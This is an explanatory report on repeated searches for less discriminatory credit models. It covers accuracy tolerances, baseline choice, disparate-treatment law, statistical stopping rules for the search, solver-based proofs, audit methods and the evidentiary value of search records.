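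Any candidate that survives needs another test on applicants the search has not used, preferably from a later period. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true AIR of 0.85, and chance gives each measured value a standard deviation of 0.02. If those errors were independent, the best candidate would appear to have an AIR of about 0.91. Retesting it on new applicants removes this exaggeration, which is smaller in practice because candidates tested on the same people share much of the same error.

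Finally, the business side of the firm usually approves or rejects the alternative. Several participants said that the fair lending team only advises. An executive can decide that an alternative costs too much, keep the original model and accept the legal risk. As a middle course, RMA suggests using the alternative for a "second look" at people the main model has declined. This can add approvals without taking any away, though the lender takes on any extra risk those borrowers bring.

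### How much accuracy to give up

Lenders often measure accuracy with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, or KS, which shows how well a model's scores separate borrowers who default from those who repay:

$$\text{KS} = \max_c \left[ F_{\text{default}}(c) - F_{\text{repay}}(c) \right]$$

Here *F*(*c*) is the share of each set of borrowers who score below *c*. If some cutoff rejects 70% of the defaulters and only 20% of those who repay, and no other cutoff separates them better, the KS is 0.50. The KS ranges from 0 for a model that does not separate the two sets at all to 1 for a model that separates them perfectly.

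A lawyer at an outside firm described modelers whose baseline model had a KS of 0.50 and whose alternatives had 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. Some of the modelers would accept nothing below 0.50. Under a relative tolerance of 2%, only the 0.49 alternative would qualify. Another outside adviser had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in *AUC* was meaningful. If every defaulter is paired with every borrower who repaid, AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the defaulter the riskier score, so a change of that size amounts to one pair in a million.

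Black and colleagues found that firms nearly always set their tolerance ad hoc. The staff responsible for model performance and those responsible for fair lending had to "hash it out", in one engineer's words. Some firms measured the loss in KS or AUC, others in simple accuracy or dollars. Several companies were "0 change", meaning they accepted no loss. Some participants wanted the CFPB to set a number, but the agency is now unlikely to.

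If a firm renegotiates the tolerance for each search, its results over time are hard to interpret. A lender that allows 2% one year and nothing the next may report that it found no alternative the second time, even though only the limit had changed.

Two of the outside advisers complained that lenders often let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% through drift before they retrain it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce disparate impact. Relman Colfax had described other lenders that use their drift limit to decide how much performance they will give up for fairness.

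The complaint is partly fair, because a lender that tolerates a 5% loss for months can't easily claim that a 1% loss would damage its business. But a lender accepts drift partly because rebuilding a model costs money, and retraining ends that loss. The loss from choosing a less accurate alternative lasts as long as the model does, and drift adds to it. A model that starts with a KS of 0.49 instead of 0.50 and then loses 5% ends up at about 0.466 instead of 0.475. If the lender retrains whenever the KS falls below 0.475, it will have to retrain the alternative sooner, but it can estimate that expense and weigh it against the smaller gap.

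### Which model a candidate has to beat

In the first search, the lender compares candidate models with its existing model. In later searches, it could compare candidates with the model then in use, the original model, or a new one built only for accuracy, and this choice can decide the outcome.

The model in use is the natural choice, but small losses then accumulate. If every round accepts a 2% relative loss against the last deployed model, the KS after *n* updates is

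$$\text{KS}_n = 0.50 \times 0.98^{\,n}$$

After five updates the KS is about 0.45, although no single round broke the rule. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants would default, and the lender wants to keep rejecting 70% of those 1,000. At a KS of 0.50, it also rejects 20% of the 9,000 applicants who would repay, or 1,800. At 0.45, it rejects 25% of them, or 2,250.

This is the worst case, since not every round will use the full tolerance. The loss can also go unnoticed. For example, the deployed model might stay at 0.50 when better data would have raised an accuracy-only model to 0.55.

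A lender that starts each round from a new model built only for accuracy avoids this, but it can lose earlier reductions in disparity. Suppose a lender tests five models on the same recent applicants, with a tolerance of 2%.

| Model | KS | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| In use now | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| New, built only for accuracy | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Candidate P | 0.495 | 0.86 |
| Candidate Q | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Candidate R | 0.465 | 0.93 |

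If the lender compares each alternative with the new accuracy-only model, P and Q both qualify, and it may choose P because P is more accurate. It could then report that its search raised the AIR from 0.81 to 0.86. But the lender never used the model with an AIR of 0.81. The AIR of the model in use has fallen from 0.91 to 0.86, and if the lender still approves half the comparison group, it now approves 25 fewer protected applicants per thousand.

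If the lender compares every candidate with the model in use, Q and R qualify. R has the smaller gap, but its KS is 7% below the best the lender could now achieve.

The best solution is probably to measure the loss of accuracy against the new accuracy-only model, and the change in disparity against the model in use. Only Q passes both tests. Accuracy losses can't accumulate, because the lender measures them against the best current model each round, and the lender will notice if earlier reductions in disparity are lost. This adds little work, since developers normally train an accuracy-only model anyway.

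Both comparisons need data on current applicants. The model in use may have had an AIR of 0.92 when the lender adopted it, but if drift has since lowered every model's AIR, 0.92 may no longer be achievable.

Sometimes no candidate will pass both tests, and the lender must choose between losing accuracy and accepting a wider gap. Accepting the wider gap carries a legal risk because a plaintiff, who normally has trouble finding an alternative, could point to the old model, which the lender built and used for a year. The lender would then have to show that the old model no longer met its needs. In the example, it could cite the old model's KS, which is 6% below the new model's.

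Another way to limit accumulated losses is to keep the first model as a permanent reference. This works for a while, but the reference gets worse as the data change. If the original model's KS falls from 0.50 to 0.44 on recent applicants, a 2% tolerance would allow a candidate with a KS of about 0.43, even when a new model could reach 0.50.

A lender can also carry earlier changes forward, for example by keeping a variable it once dropped out of every new version. This protects the earlier gain, but if each new baseline already omits the variable, nobody measures how much the omission hurts the model's performance. The lender should still train one model without these restrictions in every full round.

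### Is it disparate treatment to choose a model by its racial results?

A lender that searches after every update checks the model's results by race, changes the model and checks again. Critics call this intentional discrimination because the lender chooses one model over another based on race, even if neither model uses race as an input.

The federal government adopted this view in 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel applied it to neutral changes in its June opinion. The Justice Department had made a similar argument in April, when it joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's 2024 AI act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department argued in its complaint that recalibrating an algorithm to remove unintended disparities amounts to intentional discrimination against other groups in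 "zero-sum" settings such as hiring. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's claim that the act effectively makes firms "expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build models.

The zero-sum argument fits some decisions better than others. If an employer has ten promotions to give, helping one candidate means passing over another. A lender can approve more people in total, and the candidate model in the first worked example approved more Black applicants without approving fewer white ones. Some white applicants could still have lost out. If 30 lost their approval and 30 others gained it, the white approval rate would stay at 50%, but the first 30 might still sue. *Case Study* (2020), on a program to prevent repeat offending, notes that choosing a fairer but less predictive model to distribute a benefit always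 leaves out somebody who would have qualified under the other model. But ordinary retraining has losers too, and the objection depends on why the lender made the change.

The Mortgage Bankers Association raised the same objection in September 2026, when it challenged New Jersey's disparate impact rule in court. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's argument that race-conscious choices are the surest way to avoid liability under the rule, and that federal law bars creditors from considering race in a credit decision. The association also argues that the rule makes housing and mortgage businesses prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. If that is right, lenders in New Jersey have a strong reason to search often. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported.

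The lender's best defense is that it uses group results only to compare finished models and then scores everyone with the same model. This defense fits a search over variables and settings better than it fits adversarial debiasing or separate cutoffs by race.

Much depends on how courts read *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case about New Haven's decision to discard a firefighter promotion exam after seeing the results by race. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) reports that some researchers think the ruling might forbid correcting an algorithm's bias after the fact. Others think it allows most corrections, because the Court gave great weight to the time and money firefighters had spent preparing. Ho and Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), see a wider problem, because courts increasingly object to classifying people by race at all, and most fairness methods must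 do so to measure anything. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) argues more optimistically that an employer can take bias into account while still assessing each candidate individually.

Repeated searches look slightly more like *Ricci* than first searches. By the second round, people have applied, and the lender knows how the model treated each group. But the lender leaves past decisions in place and changes the model only for future applicants, who have no result to lose. The lender would have a weaker legal defense if it applied the new model to pending applications after seeing who was about to be denied.

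*Ricci* also gives an employer a defense for acting because of race if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A search can produce that evidence. An employer that measures an AIR of 0.80, then finds an equally accurate model with an AIR of 0.92, has good reason to expect to lose a case over the first model. The CFPB's 2026 rule makes a similar defense harder for personal loans. If federal credit law creates no disparate impact liability, a lender can't claim that it acted to avoid that liability, and would have to rely on state law.

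The Justice Department's constitutional argument applies less well to voluntary searches than to required ones. For its claim about neutral actions, the department's Office of Legal Counsel cites a 2026 Supreme Court ruling about decisions by government actors and one justice's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear another case. A private lender that searches voluntarily is neither a government actor nor following a government order. Its search still isn't legally safe, because *Ricci* was decided under Title VII, which applies to private employers, and the credit statute has its own ban on disparate treatment.

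On balance, the objection is weak against a lender that chooses among neutral models before using any of them, but strong against one that adjusts scores or cutoffs by group. A lender can strengthen its position by applying the same thresholds for acting on a gap to every group, so that it would also act on one that disadvantaged men or white applicants.

Repetition makes choosing a model more like training one. Suppose a lender scores each candidate by adding a penalty for its racial gap to its prediction error, then keeps the candidate with the lowest score. If there are only three candidates, the lender is plainly choosing among finished models. But if there are thousands, each designed in light of the last one's results, the process is much like training a model to minimize that score. A court that objected to the use of race in training might see little difference, though one engineer's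 legal department approved a search of this kind because it used group results only after each model had been trained.

### Keeping group data from the people who build the models

Many lenders respond to this legal worry by having one team build the model and another, which has the race and sex data, test it. This protects the lender from an accusation that its modelers built race into the model, but it slows the search and leaves the modelers without some of the information they need. An engineer told Black and colleagues that modelers whose model failed were not allowed to see the analysis and "would just be told to change the model".

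The lender takes on this burden again with every update. If a round needs four exchanges between the teams and each exchange takes three weeks, the round takes 12 weeks, so a lender that updates quarterly will barely finish before the next update. The lawyer at the outside firm said the arrangement requires two complete modeling teams. Another engineer wanted data scientists to consider fairness while building a model, and left a job partly because the testing team would not work that way.

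Some firms have begun to loosen the separation. Their developers build the most accurate model they can and "draw a line", and only then does the same team analyze the model's disparities. This keeps a record of the model as it was before anyone considered race and produces the accuracy-only model that a split comparison needs.

One lawyer's institution gives its modelers an automatic bias estimator, which reports some information about disparities without showing them anyone's race. The institution limits how many times they can run the estimator. The lawyer worried that someone could run 150 versions and use the results as a "backhanded way of getting to the demographic information".

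The worry has some basis, because if two versions of a model differ only in their decision on one applicant, and the estimator reports each group's exact approval rate, modelers can tell from the change which group that applicant belongs to. Rounding largely prevents this. With 1,000 applicants in each group, one decision moves the AIR by about 0.002, which is usually too small to show when the estimator reports two decimal places. Modelers would still learn which variables track race, but they need to know that to narrow the gap.

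A cap also limits less than it appears to if the lender updates its model often. Ten runs per version, with a new version every month, add up to 120 runs a year, and the modelers remember what they learned. Yet ten runs are far too few to search thousands of candidates. An automated search that tests every candidate and shows the modelers only the final few would reveal less to them and find more alternatives.

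Until recently, lenders put up with all this mainly because of regulators. Participants said they worried more about fair lending examinations than about private lawsuits, and one lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate could itself add legal risk. Bank Director's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* reports that two federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, have since stopped considering disparate impact in their examinations, while the Federal Reserve had made no similar statement. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026. But Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the CFPB's rule preserves liability for disparate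 treatment. Federal agencies have therefore removed most of the penalty a personal lender faced for not searching, but kept the disparate treatment liability that makes lenders nervous about searching.

Employers face a similar choice. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labor economists report fewer new clients for broad bias audits in recent years. They and the lawyers interviewed still advise employers to keep measuring bias, because workers and states can sue regardless of the Justice Department's position. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, says courts are unlikely to hear cases about today's decisions before President Trump's term ends. A firm that stops searching now may therefore have to defend its models under an administration that thinks it should have continued.

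## How much searching is enough each time?

Critics object that a search for less discriminatory alternatives could go on forever, because a lender can always train another candidate, which might have a smaller gap than any before it. Hays and colleagues quote a 2022 complaint by Richard Pace, who writes about AI in lending, that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". The objection matters more when a lender repeats the search, because the lender pays for every round.

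There is little legal guidance on how much a firm must search. HUD said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, then said in 2023 that some added cost would not rule one out. Both statements concern the cost of using an alternative, not the cost of looking for one. Black and colleagues ask only for reasonable efforts, so it is unclear whether a firm could stop at 50 models or would need to try 50,000.

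### The value of one more model

Hays and colleagues propose that a firm stop when another model would probably not be worth its cost. The firm first puts a figure on two things: the cost *c* of training and testing one more model, and the value *b* of reducing the gap by one unit, meaning 100 percentage points. It stops when the expected reduction in the gap falls below

$$\gamma = \frac{c}{b}$$

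Suppose a model costs \$5 and the lender would pay \$1,000 to narrow the gap by one point. Then *b* is \$100,000 and γ is 0.00005, so another model is worth training only if the lender expects it to narrow the gap by at least 0.005 points.

Let *u* be the smallest gap found so far, and *Q* the gap of the next model. The expected reduction is the chance of an improvement times its average size:

$$g(u) = P(Q<u)\times E[\,u-Q \mid Q<u\,]$$

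The lender knows neither factor, so it needs an upper limit for each.

The second factor is at most *u*, since no improvement can take the gap below zero. This limit is very cautious because it treats any better model as one that would remove the gap entirely. A lender willing to defend an assumption can use a lower limit. If models with smaller gaps are at least as rare as those with larger ones, the average improvement is at most *u*/2. If no model can have a gap below some floor *a*, the improvement is at most *u* − *a*.

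The first factor takes more work. On average, the chance that the next model beats the first *t* is 1 in *t* + 1, because each is equally likely to be the best. But the first *t* might all have been unusually bad, which would make an improvement more likely. Suppose the chance of beating the current best is really θ or more. Then every model so far has missed the best θ of the models the procedure can produce, and the probability of that is

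$$(1-\theta)^t$$

With 101 models and θ = 0.029, this comes to 5%. A lender that had decided in advance to train exactly 101 models could therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the next one had at most a 2.9% chance of being better.

A lender that checks after every model and stops when it likes the result needs a looser limit, because each check is another chance for bad luck to mislead it. Hays and colleagues derive a limit that holds at every check at once. For two or more models and a failure probability of δ, it is

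$$\bar p_t = 1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

The proof uses a fair bet. A gambler starts with \$1 and bets that each new model will miss the best θ. Each time the gambler is right, the stake grows by a factor of 1/(1−θ), and the first mistake loses everything. The proof spreads the \$1 evenly over all values of θ between 0 and 1. In a fair game, the chance that \$1 ever grows beyond 1/δ dollars is at most δ, so a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever having more than \$20. The limit is the value at which the winnings would reach that amount:

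$$\int_0^{\bar p_t}\frac{d\theta}{(1-\theta)^{t}}=\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Solving this equation gives the formula above.

### Running the rule

The procedure, which Hays and colleagues call Algorithm 1, has four steps:

1. Fix the training procedure, γ, δ and the limit on the size of an improvement.
2. Train a model and measure its gap.
3. Update the smallest gap so far and the limit on the chance of improvement.
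4. Multiply the two limits. If the product is below γ, stop and keep the best model. Otherwise return to step 2.

Only models that meet the business need count. If a model falls outside the performance tolerance, the lender discards it and trains another, which raises the cost. If one model in four qualifies, *c* is the cost of training four.

Suppose a lender has trained 101 qualifying models, the smallest gap is 0.10, and δ is 0.05. The first factor is at most

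$$1-\left(\frac{100}{0.05}+1\right)^{-1/100} = 1-2001^{-0.01}\approx 0.073$$

Multiplying by 0.10 gives about 0.007, so the lender can expect the next model to narrow the gap by at most 0.7 points. If the lender assumes that better models are at least as rare as worse ones, this limit halves. The table shows how the limits fall if the smallest gap stays at 10 points.

| Models trained | Chance of improvement, at most | Expected reduction, at most |
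|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 4.1 points |
| 61 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 101 | 7.3% | 0.73 points |
| 1,001 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

The upper bound on the chance of improvement keeps falling toward zero, so the search always ends. Before starting, the lender can calculate the maximum number of models it might need.

The number of models needed to justify stopping can be very large. At \$5 a model, stopping after 101 models is justified only if the lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at less than about \$7. A lender that values it at \$1,000 would need about 26,000 models if the smallest gap stayed at 10 points. Those models would cost about \$130,000, but removing the whole gap would be worth only \$10,000 to the lender.

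The same thing happens with other prices. Without extra assumptions, the rule ends the search only when *c* is at least *b* × *u* × the limit on the chance of improvement. Since *b* × *u* is the value of removing the remaining gap, the total cost of *t* models is at least that value times *t* times the limit. For 101 models, *t* times the limit is 7.4, so a lender whose search ends there has spent at least seven times the value it assigned to removing the remaining gap.

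The rule is therefore a poor way to set a budget, but it can still provide useful evidence. Because the limit holds at every check, a lender can stop when its money runs out and report how much the next model could be expected to add. Hays and colleagues point out that a firm need not fix the cost in advance. They also suggest treating a firm's decision to stop as evidence of how little it values a smaller gap. In this example, stopping after 11 models would be worthwhile only if the lender valued a point at about \$1.20 or less.

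A lender that repeats the same kind of search can save money by choosing the number of models beforehand. If it commits to 40 models and doesn't stop early, it can set the same 7.3% limit that would require 101 models if it checked constantly.

### What the experiments found

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the New York mortgage data described earlier and on two other datasets. In one, called Adult, models used census records to predict who earned more than \$50,000 a year. In the other, from the Folktables collection, models predicted who was employed in Alabama in 2018. Because the researchers had trained thousands of models of each type, they could calculate the true expected gain from training one more and compare it with the limit.

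After about 60 models, the true gain per model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point on every dataset and for every model type. In several cases, it was extremely small after fewer than ten models. Following the rule usually meant training tens of models more than necessary. The rule did worse on the mortgage data, and on all three datasets when the models were logistic regressions.

The limit can be cautious, as a rough calculation shows. The random forests in the mortgage data had an average gap of 19.2 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the gaps are normally distributed, the best of 101 forests will typically have a gap of about 6 points. One more forest would then be expected to reduce that gap by about 0.01 points, whereas the limit allows for a reduction of 0.45 points.

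The finding about 60 models is therefore a better practical guide than the limit, at least for lenders whose searches resemble the experiments. Lenders with far more than 3,000 records should gain less from retraining. The finding also applies only to repeating one randomized training procedure, so a lender that has retrained one design 60 times may still gain a lot by changing the variables or the type of model.

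For small models, computing cost is hardly a reason to stop at 60. Hays and colleagues estimated that training about four million models would cost \$165 on rented servers. Credit models use far more data and cost more to train, but the staff time for checking variables and reviewing candidates may still cost more than the training.

The researchers also tried a second algorithm, which estimates the typical size of an improvement from the models instead of using a worst-case value. At δ = 0.05, it first needs 74 models to find the boundary of the best third. It also divides the 5% allowance for error among three estimates, which loosens its limit on the chance of improvement. On these datasets, its overall limits were slightly worse than the simpler algorithm's.

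The guarantee should fail in at most 5% of searches. It almost never failed when the simulated lender knew each model's true gap, but real lenders have to measure gaps on a limited number of people. With measured gaps, the failure rate was zero for ordinary models on the mortgage data, between 0.6% and 7.7% on Adult, and between 16% and 38% on Folktables. For models trained with a limit on the gap, it reached 48%. These rates may be too low because each simulated search ended after 100 models.

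The failures come from an assumption about measurement error. The best-looking model usually has a larger true gap than the test suggests, and the guarantee requires that this difference not shrink, on average, as the search continues. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their simulation, which drew repeatedly from a fixed pool of models, and expect the assumption to hold in real searches. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no real search to test it on. Until someone tests it, a lender shouldn't treat the 5% as exact, especially if its test set is small.

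### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one dataset and one training procedure, which the lender must fix in advance. The procedure can be broad, for example choosing the type of model, the variables and the settings at random each time. But it can't use the results of earlier models to choose later ones, as one engineer's firm, described earlier, does. A lender can still experiment freely first, as long as it then fixes the procedure and counts only the models it trains afterwards.

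Any update that changes the data or the procedure requires a new guarantee, because retraining on this year's loans or adding a variable changes the range of gaps the procedure can produce. The lender can still use last year's round to decide which assumptions are reasonable, such as how small a gap its models could ever have, but it has to settle them before the new round begins.

The guarantee also limits only the average gain from another model. Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 10 points, and one in a thousand new models would have no gap while the rest would be no improvement. The expected gain from one more model is then only 0.01 points, well within the limit after 101 models. The guarantee could be valid even though the lender's own procedure could produce a far better model, which a plaintiff might later find.

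### Errors add up across rounds

A lender that updates monthly and accepts a 5% risk of failure in each round runs a much larger risk over a year. If the rounds are independent, the chance that at least one guarantee fails could be as high as

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%$$

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of rounds, which allows about 0.42% for each. The total risk then stays at or below 5% even if the rounds are not independent. They usually won't be, because each month's training data largely repeat the previous month's.

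The correction adds little burden for the lender. In the worked case, it raises the limit on the chance of improvement from 7.3% to 9.6%, and the lender can bring the limit back to 7.3% by training 138 models instead of 101.

A lender that doesn't know how many rounds it will run can allow less for each successive one. For round *k* it could use

$$\delta_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

That gives 2.5% to the first round, 0.83% to the second and 0.42% to the third. The total never exceeds 5%, no matter how many rounds there are. By the twelfth round, the lender needs about 175 models to get the 7.3% limit.

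The lender needs this correction only if it wants to claim that all its guarantees hold. In a dispute over a single version, the ordinary 5% is enough, as long as nobody picked that version because its search looked weak.

### Proving that no alternative exists

For linear models, the method that Gillis and colleagues built can show that no alternative exists, which the stopping rule can't do. It gives each person in the data a variable that equals 1 if the model makes a mistake about that person and 0 otherwise. A program called a solver then looks for the weights that produce the smallest gap with no more mistakes of either kind than the baseline makes.

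The solver divides the possible weights into regions and discards any region that it can show contains no model better than the best found so far. It tracks the smallest gap it has found and a lower bound on the gap for any linear model. When the two are equal, no linear model can do better on those data. If time runs out when the smallest gap is 4 points and the lower bound is 3, the lender knows that more searching could reduce the gap by at most 1 point. The stopping rule doesn't provide a limit on the total gain from more searching.

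Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of baseline model and three conditions: ordinary use, a tighter standard for approval, and a population with fewer good borrowers. They measured the gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers rejected. The solver found a model with a smaller gap in every audit. In 14 of them it also proved, within an hour and often within minutes, that no linear model could do better.

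Search results can go out of date when the data change. Using data on home equity loans, Gillis and colleagues compared people with short credit files to everyone else. Their solver reduced the gap between the groups from 13.9 points to 3.3. When they removed a tenth of the good borrowers from the data, the smallest gap it could find was 9.5 points. Less than half of the original improvement was still available, even though the baseline model was the same. They conclude that lenders need to audit consistently.

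On new test data, the alternative still had a smaller gap in 15 of the 18 audits, but by the published error rates, only two alternatives matched or beat the baseline on both kinds of error. In one audit of German credit records, the alternative approved 62% of the bad borrowers in the test data, while the baseline approved 34%. The alternative also rejected fewer good borrowers, but few lenders would consider the two models equivalent. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and the solver had used a fifth of them to choose the weights.

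For more flexible models, a proof is usually infeasible. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that deciding whether any rule has a smaller gap at the same level of performance is *NP-complete*. In the worst case, every known exact method takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The problem resembles choosing numbers from a long list that add up to an exact total. Each type of applicant adds a fixed amount to one side of the gap, and the lender needs a combination in which these amounts cancel out.

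Finding a rule whose gap is nearly the smallest possible is much easier, and Laufer and colleagues also give an efficient method for doing so. If an alternative has to be better by some minimum amount, a lender can get close enough that no other rule would qualify. That weakens the excuse that searching is too hard. But the method assumes full knowledge of the population, whereas a lender has only a sample and has to find a rule that works on new people.

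A lender might instead argue that some gap is unavoidable because the groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only for extremely accurate models. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 in the comparison group and 800 in the protected group would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people. A lender could equalize approvals by rejecting 100 good applicants from the comparison group. It would then approve 1,600 of the 1,700 good applicants and no bad ones, so the share of good applicants approved minus the share of bad ones approved would be 0.94.

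The KS statistic measures the same difference at the best cutoff, and the lender in the earlier examples had a KS of 0.50. So a rule with no gap could perform far better than that lender's model. This rule shows that a gap is not mathematically necessary, but the lender cannot use it because it depends on knowing in advance who will repay.

### Estimating what is possible from a few small models

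Plaintiffs and outside auditors usually can't repeat a firm's search. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate whether an alternative exists without training a model as large as the firm's. The method estimates a *frontier*, the lowest prediction error a model can achieve at each size of gap. If a firm's model is far from the frontier, the firm could have had a smaller gap with no more error.

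The method uses a *scaling law*, a formula for how results change as models and datasets grow. In simplified form,

$$\text{lowest error}=C_1+\frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}}+\frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}}+h(\text{gap})$$

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of training records. The function *h* gives the shape of the frontier and contains three more constants. A larger model or dataset lowers the whole frontier but leaves its shape unchanged, so one can estimate the shape using small models.

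An auditor trains several small models, each with a different penalty on the gap, and plots each model's error and gap on test data. The auditor then fits the seven constants to the best of these points, enters the sizes of the firm's model and dataset, and calculates the frontier. The firm has to share only those two sizes, a small sample of training data and some test data. Firms often refuse to share more, calling it a trade secret.

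Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. That is the bare minimum, because the method fits seven constants and seven points would leave none to check the result. Their tests used 300 models for each model size and 10,000 invented records. The fitted curves were close to the measured ones, but several sets of constants fit about equally well. The researchers varied only model size, not the amount of data, and did not test the method on real lending or hiring decisions.

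Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative because an auditor's models will rarely reach the true frontier, so the auditor will underestimate how much better a firm could do. That holds for the points the auditor measures, but if the auditor extends the curve to a much larger model using the wrong constants, the estimate could be too high or too low.

The method suits large models, such as those that score video interviews, better than ordinary credit models, which usually take little compute to retrain. A firm with a large model might also use it between full searches to check whether an update has made further improvement possible.

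### Why the best candidate looks fairer in testing than in use

The best of many candidates usually owes part of its small measured gap to luck, which is why the lender has to retest it on new applicants. If true gaps and measurement errors both follow normal distributions and are independent, the improvement that lasts is

$$\text{measured improvement}\times\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

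where each σ is a standard deviation. Suppose a lender trains 100 boosted-tree models whose true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the mortgage experiment, and each approves about half of all applicants. The table compares the best-looking model with the average one.

| Test applicants in each group | Measured improvement | Improvement that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 1.6 points |
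| 20,000 | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |

The search with less data appears nearly twice as successful as the search with more data, but it actually achieves about half as much. Errors that the models share would make this exaggeration smaller in practice.

Laufer and colleagues found a similar difference between large and small datasets. They repeatedly drew 100 models from a pool of 10,000, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and tested it on another. On the Adult data, which have more than 30,000 records, the chosen model's gap on new people was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's, depending on the method. Performance also improved with random forests. On the German credit data, the search produced no statistically significant reduction.

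Even on the Adult data, the lender would often have chosen the wrong model. In 30% to 73% of the searches, the model that looked best was also the best of the 100 on new people. On the German data, the figure was below 2%, hardly better than the 1% expected from choosing at random.

Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts and firms should judge an alternative by how it can reasonably be expected to perform, not by its measured results. Their extreme example is a rule that approves only the people who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and leaves no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, yet no lender could use it. Flexible models can memorize their data in less obvious ways, so a complex alternative needs better evidence than a simple one.

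A firm can also exploit this luck. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, name the practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women in Boston mortgage data, and repeated the test with ten random divisions of the records. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 points, about twice that of any other type, but on one division its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A firm that reported only that division could present the type of model with the largest average gap as the fairest.

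They recommend that firms repeat fairness tests over several splits of the data, report margins of error, and commit to a testing plan in advance. They also suggest that regulators test models on hypothetical applicants whose details the firm doesn't know, and change those applicants regularly so that firms can't learn to pass. Repeating tests and reporting margins of error are easy to adopt, because developers already do both when they check accuracy.

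Repeated rounds create the same problem more slowly. If a lender keeps its best designs each month and retests them on the same applicants, designs that scored well by chance will tend to keep scoring well. After enough rounds, those applicants' data is effectively part of the training data, even though no model has trained on it. The lender therefore needs new test applicants for each round.

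## How do records of past searches help or hurt in a later dispute?

Each round leaves a *search record* of the data, the candidates, their results, the decision and the reasons for it. The lender may not need the record until years later, when an examiner asks about the model or a rejected applicant sues. The record can then help by showing that the lender looked for alternatives, or hurt by showing that the lender found one and turned it down.

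### What a record can prove

Both sides can use the same record at each step of a disparate impact case.

| Question in dispute | How the record can help the lender | How it can help the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model have a disparate impact? | It shows a small gap for the version in use | It shows a large gap in the lender's own figures |
| Did the model meet a business need? | It states the need and the performance tolerance before the search | It shows a tolerance that changes from round to round |
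| Did a less discriminatory alternative exist? | It lists the candidates and why each one failed | It contains a working candidate that the lender refused |

Plaintiffs often struggle at the first step because they don't know who belongs to which group. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, whose software compares applications with job requirements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had none of the group-membership data the applicants requested (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). Workday now argues that the applicants' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained contained no ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A record of the AIR for every group would have spared the applicants much of this difficulty.

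At the second step, the record helps most if the lender defined its business need before it saw any candidates. But if later records show that the tolerance changed while the business stayed the same, a plaintiff can argue that the lender adjusted the tolerance to suit the results.

At the third step, the record can show that the lender looked for alternatives, but not that none existed. A lender could train 2,000 candidates, find none acceptable, and still lose if the plaintiff's expert then builds an acceptable model with a variable the lender never tried. The stopping rule's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it limits only the average gain from one more model of the same kind. The record would still give the lender grounds to question the expert's model if, for example, it showed that similar candidates had looked good at first and then failed on later applicants.

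Evidence of effort may satisfy an examiner. A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that regulators expected the bank to document its searches, and that the bank did so to "show we've done our homework". That evidence counts for less in court if a usable alternative existed.

### The business justification memo

When a lender wants to launch a model that has a disparate impact, its staff often prepare a *business justification memo* for regulators, sometimes as a report or slide deck. An outside adviser to lenders told Black and colleagues that the memo covers the model, its variables, its performance, the test results and whether the lender found any viable alternatives. If the lender found some, it also explains "why they weren't taken, or why they were implemented".

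Many interviewees had seen fair lending work turn into what Black and colleagues call "defensive documentation", which justifies a disparity to a regulator instead of reducing it. One engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search, which the engineer considered very different from wanting to find a better model. The interviews can't show what share of memos are like this.

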